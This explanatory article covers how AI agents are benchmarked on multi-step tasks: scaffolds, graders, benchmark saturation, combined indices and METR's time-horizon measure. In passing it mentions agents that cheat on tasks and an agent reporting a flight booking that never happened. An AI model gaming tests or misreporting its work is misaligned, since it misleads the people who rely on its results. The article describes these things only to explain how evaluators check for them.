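# Comparing frontier AI models on multi-step agentic tasks, and what developer adoption says about capability

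## What a score on a multi-step task measures

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can write a function, but it cannot open the file where the function belongs, run the program or check whether the change worked. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it do these things. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Developers use agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, and one job can take hundreds of steps.

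AI companies and independent testers compare models on multi-step tasks by giving agents a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and publishing the percentage each agent completes. That percentage depends on the whole setup, including the model, although tables of results usually list one model per row, which makes it look like a property of the model alone. A single run is enough to show the other parts of the setup.

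### One run, from instruction to grade

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a small coding task in which an agent must fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password. An agent would work through this task using the kind of loop that Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The software first assembles a prompt, which is the model's input. The prompt contains the user's instruction, some standing rules, the name of the working folder and a list of available tools, such as a shell for running commands. The model's reply is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here the first reply would probably be a request to print the login code. The software runs that command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The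 next reply requests an edit, which the software makes, and the one after that requests a run of the project's tests. One test fails, and the software adds the error message to the prompt, so the next request is for a different edit. The tests pass on the second run. The model then replies with a short message reporting the fix, and the loop stops because that reply contains no tool request.

The prompt grows with every step and can outgrow the context window, which is the most text the model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, and the model loses whatever that version leaves out.

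After the run, a separate check tests whether the bug is fixed, because the agent's closing message is not evidence that it is. Anthropic points out that an agent can report that it has booked a flight, but the task succeeds only if a reservation exists in the database. For the login task, the guide proposes tests that try an empty and a missing password, a check that the security log shows a blocked attempt, and a second model that rates the quality of the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of bug reports from Python projects, uses only tests. A run passes if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass.

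The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is everything in this run that assembled prompts, ran commands and decided when to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, controlling the loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying and restraining what the agent does. The environment is whatever the actions change, here the files and the program. The grader is the tests, model or people that decide whether the run succeeded. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every model output, tool call and tool result. Strictly, "agent" means the model and the scaffold together, so any test of an agent tests both.

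### A score belongs to a combination

A benchmark score averages the grades over all the tasks. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so careful testers run each task several times; the average then estimates pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, a comparison of five models across several scaffolds, write the score as S with three subscripts, for scaffold, model and benchmark. Adding the limits on time, money and steps gives

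S(model, scaffold, task set, budget)

Ranking models by their scores assumes that only the models differ. Suppose one company runs model A in its own scaffold with eight hours per task, and another runs model B on the same tasks in a different scaffold with two hours. The gap between the published scores combines the effects of model, scaffold and time, so it can't be used on its own to work out how much came from the models. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this an identification problem and compares it to testing wings. Engineers put two wing shapes in the same wind tunnel, because flying them on different aircraft would mix the effect of the wing with the effect of everything else.

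If a tester holds the other three terms fixed, the gap in scores can be attributed to the models, but only at those fixed values. On one set of command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in one scaffold and lost to it in the other three that ran both models. But *ShellBench* (2026) compared 18 models in five scaffolds and found that changing the model moved scores far more than changing the scaffold did. The two effects were similar in size only among the five top scorers.

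Capability here means what a model can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. A test measures it only indirectly, because the score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the model's best performance through scaffold, prompt, tools and budget. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or weak elicitation. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, cites an example from the developer MiniMax. MiniMax reports that its model scores 23 percentage points lower on tau-bench, a test built around simulated customer service, when the tester uses the generic interface that most providers support instead of the company's own.

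### Why length matters

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and nobody repairs errors. The whole run then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Two models with p = 0.99 and p = 0.999 would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, which most testers would call a tie. On a 100-step task, the first would succeed about 37% of the time and the second about 90%.

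*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its success rate drops to a chosen level s. The answer is roughly ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right. At s = 0.5, that gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the model handle tasks about ten times longer. This is the best reason to compare models on long tasks. However, long tasks also magnify scaffold errors, and a scaffold that garbles one tool result in a hundred lowers the score as much as a model that errs one time in a hundred.

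But the formula describes real agents poorly. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small jobs that an agent does by sending requests to web services, such as renewing an expired login token and then fetching a reading. Agents attempted the jobs singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of the chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the chains that showed no sign of a mismatch between instructions and grader, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

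Some of that gap comes from the grading. The grader for a chain checks only the last job and any earlier ones that something later depends on, so an agent need not do all 20. The median successful run on the 20-job chains made just 14 calls. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the steps not being independent, since a model that copes with the early jobs in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones. They do not estimate how much of the 33 points the grading explains, so the gap does not measure how well agents recover from errors.

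A made-up example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose an agent makes no errors on the easier half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the harder half. Its average step accuracy is still 99%. If each task takes 100 steps, the agent completes all of the easier tasks and about 13% of the harder ones, or 57% overall, while the formula gives 37%.

The same mixing makes it hard to tell how an agent's chance of failing changes during a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, which would give each agent a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. He has since concluded that the rate probably falls as the task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual data cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure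 rate, can produce the same falling curve. Zhao's experiments suggest that longer tasks lower accuracy even without accumulated mistakes. Two open models were less accurate on the same first steps when the task had twice as many steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

A score on a multi-step task also depends on how often the model repairs its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model in which each step of a clean run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step of a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of ending in irreversible failure. If the agent never repairs errors, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about six in ten do. The parameters are only illustrative, but they show that two models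 with equal error rates can have very different scores.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 trajectories, most of them from coding and terminal tasks that averaged around 30 steps. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. That is far too often to fit a formula that assumes no repair, though most of these runs still failed. A wrong step also made the next one 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a trajectory that shows how this can happen. An agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

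A hard task produces many errors, so streaks of errors alone do not prove that one error causes the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this more directly by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier work on a simple adding task. The model's later accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so it may matter less for current agents than the streaks suggest.

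Recovery depends heavily on whether the agent finds out that something went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because error messages revealed the mistakes, while agents operating a computer noticed the problem and stayed stuck. They attribute recovery to the task and its feedback, not to the scaffold. The matched runs that Li and colleagues read, though few, make that hard to accept in full, because feedback reaches the model only through the scaffold. In one pair, Kimi K3 issued the same faulty command in both scaffolds, and the command hung. One scaffold cut it off after 300 seconds and reported the timeout, and the model then found the cause and finished the task. The other scaffold waited until the deadline.

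Even n, the number of steps, depends on the scaffold as well as the task. On the same 63 tasks, GPT-6 Astra made 2,560 model calls in one scaffold (about 41 per task) and 11,879 in another (about 189 per task), and it scored lower in the second. So pⁿ explains why small differences grow with task length, but it is not a sound basis for predicting a long-task score from a short-task one.

### Four questions that sound like one

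People who ask which model is better may want to know which is more capable, which product works best, which is the best value or which is most used, and each of these questions requires different evidence.

To compare capability, only the model should change between runs. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for this, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code when the aim is to learn how far the best systems can go. Comparing products is easier in one respect, because a customer who buys Claude Code or Codex gets the model and scaffold together, so there is no need to separate them. Each model should run in its native scaffold, the one its own vendor ships. Running a model in a rival vendor's scaffold is a poor test of both capability and products. According to Zhu and colleagues, it measures how well the model tolerates software designed for another model.

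Judging a model's value requires its cost and success rate from the same runs. On the 20-job chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% at 17 cents a run and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 69.1% at 0.8 cents, or about 23 cents per success against just over one cent. These figures leave out the cost of finding and fixing failures. The error ranges overlap almost entirely, but if the 3.6-point gap is real, GPT-5.5 becomes the better buy once a failure costs more than about $4.50 to find and fix, which is less than a few minutes of an engineer's time costs.

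The last question is about usage share, a model's share of tokens (the units of text that models process), requests, spending or survey answers. Counts of these answer the question directly, but they are only indirect evidence of capability, since people also choose models because of price, an employer's contract or a tool's default. The result also depends on the unit counted. Measured in requests, GPT-6 Astra's use was more than four times as high in the scaffold where it solved fewer of the 63 tasks.

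## Choosing tasks that tell strong models apart

Which tasks to use depends on what the tester wants to know. A bank that needs a model to answer customers and a software company that needs one to fix bugs could test the same two models and each rightly pick a different one. So the tester should describe the intended work before looking at any benchmark, then find tasks that resemble it, that the best models sometimes fail, and that somebody can grade.

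### What makes a task useful

A long task is worth running only if its steps depend on one another. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark of professional computer work called Agents' Last Exam, separate workflows from single actions. They reject applying a colour filter in a video editor, which is one local edit, but accept moving a running cheetah into footage of another race, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out frame by frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours. These steps depend on one another because a sloppy cut-out spoils the later ones.

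The tasks also need headroom, meaning that the best models still fail some of them. If model A passes a task with probability p and model B passes it with probability q, the task adds p − q, divided by the number of tasks, to the gap between their scores. A task that both models always pass or both always fail adds nothing. Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent does by typing commands, shows the effect. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 percentage points on version 2.1 (83.8% to 78.9%). On the harder version 3.0, the gap was 12.7 points (33.8% to 21.1%).

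But hard tasks don't always separate models. Four models tied at 34.7% on Senior SWE-bench, a set of hard programming tasks, in results published by Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund benchmarks. Tasks can also be too hard. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 freelance projects on which the best agent at launch, Manus, completed six, or 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two, so only one project separated each agent from the next.

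Benchmark tasks need results that someone can check, but this often makes them less realistic. Sun and colleagues reject "design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody can objectively judge whether the agent succeeded. They would accept rebuilding a particular existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original, but that task leaves out the design work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that most benchmarks have this problem because their tasks are well defined and self-contained, while in real workplaces the goals may shift and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore weaker evidence that a model can do such work.

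Tasks should also be new to the model. Sun and colleagues released only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to rotate private ones into the public set over time. Keeping tasks private, however, prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

An organisation that wants to compare models can often build a better task set from its own finished jobs than it could download. These jobs resemble the intended work, come with a result that somebody accepted, and may never have been on the internet. A trial run with several models will show which tasks are too easy to keep. The Terminal-Bench team removes a task once every model of the latest generation, in every model family, solves it five times out of five. If a tester instead removed the tasks that Claude always solves, regardless of how other models did, the remaining set would make Claude look weaker than it is.

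### Five designs in late 2026

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks across software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Outside contributors write the tasks, and reviewers check each one by running a strong agent, a reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat. Every task has an eight-hour limit, which the best models rarely reach. When the agent stops, the benchmark software copies its output, such as a database, a formal proof or a musical score, into a separate container and runs the tests there. The human reference is the worked solution, which proves that the task is possible but doesn't provide a human score for comparison.

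The maintainers revise the task set continually, so any score needs a version number. Testers must rerun the agents when the first digit changes, but need only regrade the saved output when the second does. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, lists a version 4.1 alongside its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, with the same 66 tasks and updated graders.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* describes ALE-CLI as the part of the exam that an agent can do from a terminal. Professionals supply the exam's tasks by submitting projects that took them days or weeks. One task is to turn a company's annual filing into structured data, and another is to find out why a payment system is failing. The grader compares the agent's output with a hidden reference answer. Li and colleagues used 99 ALE-CLI tasks, most with a two-hour limit, and gave partial credit.

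Those partial-credit scores are not directly comparable to the strict pass rates that usually head the full exam's leaderboard. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of tasks but scores 77.4% with partial credit. The gap between models also varies by release. On an earlier set of 147 tasks, Snorkel AI had Claude Opus 5.5 four points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On v1.1, with each model in the same scaffold as before, the lead is 0.8 points, or one task.

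Of the five, the Remote Labor Index compares agents with people most directly. Its projects come from paid work by 358 freelancers on Upwork and include 3D models, videos, audio and architectural plans. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equal. Agreement among evaluators is 94.4%. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the 240 projects private.

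Because early scores were so low, evaluators also compare pairs of AI deliverables, which can show that one failed project is better than another. These evaluations take expert time, so testing a new agent is slow and expensive. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, so it cannot test whether an agent would ask the right question before starting.

FrontierCode addresses a weakness in benchmarks that grade code by running tests. METR, a Berkeley group that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers review 296 changes written by AI for its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the automated tests, some because they failed to do the job or broke other code, and others only because they were badly written.

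More than 20 open-source developers built FrontierCode's tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. In version 1.1, hidden tests check the code's behaviour, and a rubric written by the maintainer covers areas such as style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 2.0, from October 2026, has 132 private tasks. A pass predicts that the maintainer would merge the change, though the maintainer may not have read it.

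The tau-bench family covers customer service. In Sierra's original design, a second language model plays a customer, and the agent talks to it while looking up and changing records in a company database. The agent must also follow a written policy, for example on who can get a refund. The grader compares the final database with the one that a correct resolution would leave, so the human reference is an expected outcome, not a person's performance. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the customer must also take actions, so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair. The newer τ³-Banking makes the agent find the relevant rules in a large, unstructured knowledge base.

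The table lists recent leading scores for the benchmarks with a fixed number of tasks. The third column shows how many percentage points one task is worth.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One task | Leading scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 1.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |
| ALE-CLI, partial credit | 99 | 1.0 | GPT-6 Astra 58.5% in PI, 56.3% in Codex; Claude Opus 5 54.3% in Claude Code | Li and colleagues, October 2026 |
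| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 | 0.8 | Gemini 4 Carbon 45.9%, Kimi 3.1 Pro 43.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% | Snorkel AI, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 0.4 | Claude Fable 5.2 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 0.8 | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1% | Anthropic, November 2026 |

Most of these leads are small. About two tasks separate first from third on Terminal-Bench, and six separate first from sixth on Agents' Last Exam. The gap on the Remote Labor Index is much larger, at nearly 50 projects, but the figures come from the leading model's developer, in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

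### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer rank them. SWE-bench Pro was hard at first but stopped being useful within a year. OpenAI had recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older set of Python bug reports that Epoch AI now labels "Flawed". The tests work the same way in both, but SWE-bench Pro requires agents to add a feature to an existing program. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken, often because the tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. It then withdrew its recommendation.

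If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 70%. At least ten points of the top score of 80.3% must therefore come from passes on broken tasks, which is about one pass in eight. Some of these passes may come from tests that accept incomplete work, and others from lucky guesses or remembered answers. A lead of a few points at that level could come entirely from such passes.

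The same thing happened to MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Lee reports that the best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and that GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. At 90.2%, faulty questions could account for up to two-thirds of the remaining wrong answers. Tests generally have this problem near their ceiling, because as models solve the sound tasks, broken ones make up a growing share of the failures.

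Small differences in set-up also start to decide the order. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has Claude Fable 5.1 first at 91.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. But *Terminal-Bench 2.1* from Vals AI, another testing firm, has GPT-6 Astra second at 87.3% and Fable 5.1 fourth at 85.0%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the first gap is a little over one task and the second is about two. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark, though it could still be useful for comparing smaller models that fail more of the tasks.

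Headroom can disappear quickly. Terminal-Bench reports that when Terminal-Bench-Science launched with 70 research tasks, the best agent solved 30.0% of them. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports scores at or near the maximum on three other benchmarks at the model's release: 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

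One response is to keep replacing tasks, as Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam do. Another is to make tasks much larger. The Terminal-Bench team has published three "Challenges", each a single large project that an agent must complete alone. Finishing one would be a clear milestone, but a single task can't rank two models that both fail it or both finish it, so the team presents the Challenges as a complement to the ordinary benchmark.

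### Why rankings disagree

Even sound, unsaturated benchmarks put models in different orders. The results of Li and colleagues show this well because they ran the same models in the same scaffold on more than one task set. In a scaffold called openJiuwen, the scores were:

| Model | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.3% | 41.3% |
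| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.3% | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra leads both columns, but the order of Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 differs between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro is half a point behind Claude on professional workflows and 33 points behind on command-line work. The five models would look fairly close to someone who saw only the ALE-CLI column.

Grading is probably part of the explanation. ALE-CLI gives credit for a partly correct result and Terminal-Bench doesn't, so a model that usually completes most of a task does much better under ALE-CLI's rule. The choice of rule can even reverse the ranking of two models for the same work. On Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 passes slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% against 42.6%), but GPT-6 Astra earns more partial credit (73.1% against 71.6%). Partial credit is the more useful figure when unfinished work still has value,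 as with a half-finished spreadsheet that may save an analyst an hour. The pass rate is more useful for tasks like database migration, where a half-finished job is worse than none.

The models also have different strengths. Among the benchmarks listed with Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Grok 4.6 leads on financial workflows, Gemini 4 Argon on legal ones and GPT-6 Astra on scientific work in a terminal. But a model can also rank first because a stronger one is missing from the list, so it helps to check which models were included. The October Terminal-Bench leaderboard on the same page has Claude Opus 5.5 first at 64.8%, but it omits Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, which took the top two places in the later results from Artificial Analysis.

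### What a combined index gains and hides

Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one score, because no single benchmark covers everything or stays useful indefinitely. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now at version 5.0.2, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, so a lucky result on one changes the total only a little.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and it chooses the values that best fit all known scores under the formula

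expected score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch can use those scores to link the two benchmarks. It can then place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even if they have no benchmark in common. This is the main advantage over a plain average, which stops working when benchmarks are retired.

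The scale is less precise than its decimals suggest. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126.2, with a range from 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, at 126.5, with a range from 122.1 to 128.9. Because these ranges overlap, the index can't be used to tell which model was more capable.

The formula also cannot represent the reversals that Li and colleagues found. Each benchmark's curve rises with capability, so if model A has a higher C than model B, the formula predicts that A will score higher on every benchmark. Treating reversals as error is reasonable for tracking progress over several years, when the differences in general ability are very large, but much less so for choosing between two leading models released in the same month.

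An average hides the same information. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 of its index in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Yet Snorkel AI reports scores on Terminal-Bench-Science of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 40.0% for Fable 5.1. On LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design code libraries, Fable 5.1 leads by 47.5% to 45.1%. In an average of nine equally weighted tests, a 28-point lead on one test raises the average by only about three points, which a few small deficits on other tests can cancel. The 28-point gap would matter far more than the tie to a laboratory choosing a model for data analysis.

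An index's components reflect a judgement about which work matters, and they can change between versions. Version 4.3 moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and added a test of office automation, so a model's score could change even if the model did not. An index is still a sensible way to pick three or four candidates, as long as their scores come from the same version. The tester can then run those candidates on tasks that resemble the intended work.

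## Measuring task difficulty in human working time

A 45% pass rate means little to someone who has not seen the tasks, and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit. METR, the group that had maintainers review AI-written code, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, a scale most people already understand. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which it should succeed about half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes.

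A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work unattended, though people often read it that way. Agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent that runs all night has not shown a long horizon if a person could have done the same work in twenty minutes. Many short tasks don't add up to a long one either. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because separate people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system where each fix reveals the next problem.

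### From timed people to a fitted curve

The first suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, security and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The last seven were eight-hour research-engineering problems from RE-Bench. One 56-minute task was to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples.

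METR pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in the later, 228-task suite had no usable measurement, so METR used an expert's value.

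The agent then attempts each task six times. After checking for cheating, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

p(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that make the agent's results most likely, giving each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithms of the lengths, only their ratio matters, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight to sixteen.

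Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of h = 4 hours and a slope of b = 0.6. A one-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. For a sixteen-hour task, two doublings above the horizon, the chance is about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which b(log2 h − log2 t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons.

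The same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of just over one minute, but that figure is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the founding paper, later published a list of caveats for METR and estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if broken tasks capped scores at 98%, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

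A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length also rarely has a 50% chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts. So a task's length leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model, and testers learn more from adding new tasks than from rerunning old ones.

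### From the first suite to the tasks of November 2026

The horizon of the best models on the first suite, published in March 2025, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Those tasks soon became too easy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

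The new suite changed the results of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
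| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |

The models ranked in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the first suite and 1.5 times on the second. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance, and less to new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Counting only from 2024, it was 89 days.

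Within weeks, the new suite was also nearly saturated. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of where the strongest models start to fail.

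METR's next update used new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, between the two recent rates from Time Horizon 1.1. The 27 hours is closer to Cotra's first forecast than to the second, but because the tasks are different, it doesn't directly test either forecast, and dividing it by Opus 4.6's 12 hours wouldn't measure progress.

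METR also included work that depends on judgement, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when software can check the answer, which is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction. The 27-hour figure therefore describes the kind of work that models have had the most opportunity to train on.

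Kinniment and colleagues' full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cost is part of the problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

A deeper problem, according to Cotra, is that very long tasks may not really be single tasks. A team can work on parts of a month-long software project in parallel, but it can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test. If agents could divide up work this way, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the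 calendar time a large team would need.

### Comparing two models by their horizons

The ratio between two horizons can overstate the difference in results. With a slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon raises the chance of success on a task from 50% to about 65%. A 20% longer horizon raises it only to 54%, or about one more success on 31 long tasks. At the current doubling time, a 20% lead equals less than a month of progress.

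METR's time horizon estimates have wide intervals. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from its task families, tasks and runs. A sample with unusually hard tasks lowers a model's estimated horizon, but it tends to lower other models' horizons too, so a comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

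Some errors in the human times cancel in the same way. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between two models' horizons is still correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

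Measured task time also depends on who does the work. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a four-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's work. This difference matters to a manager deciding what to delegate, but much less to someone choosing between two models that did the same tasks.

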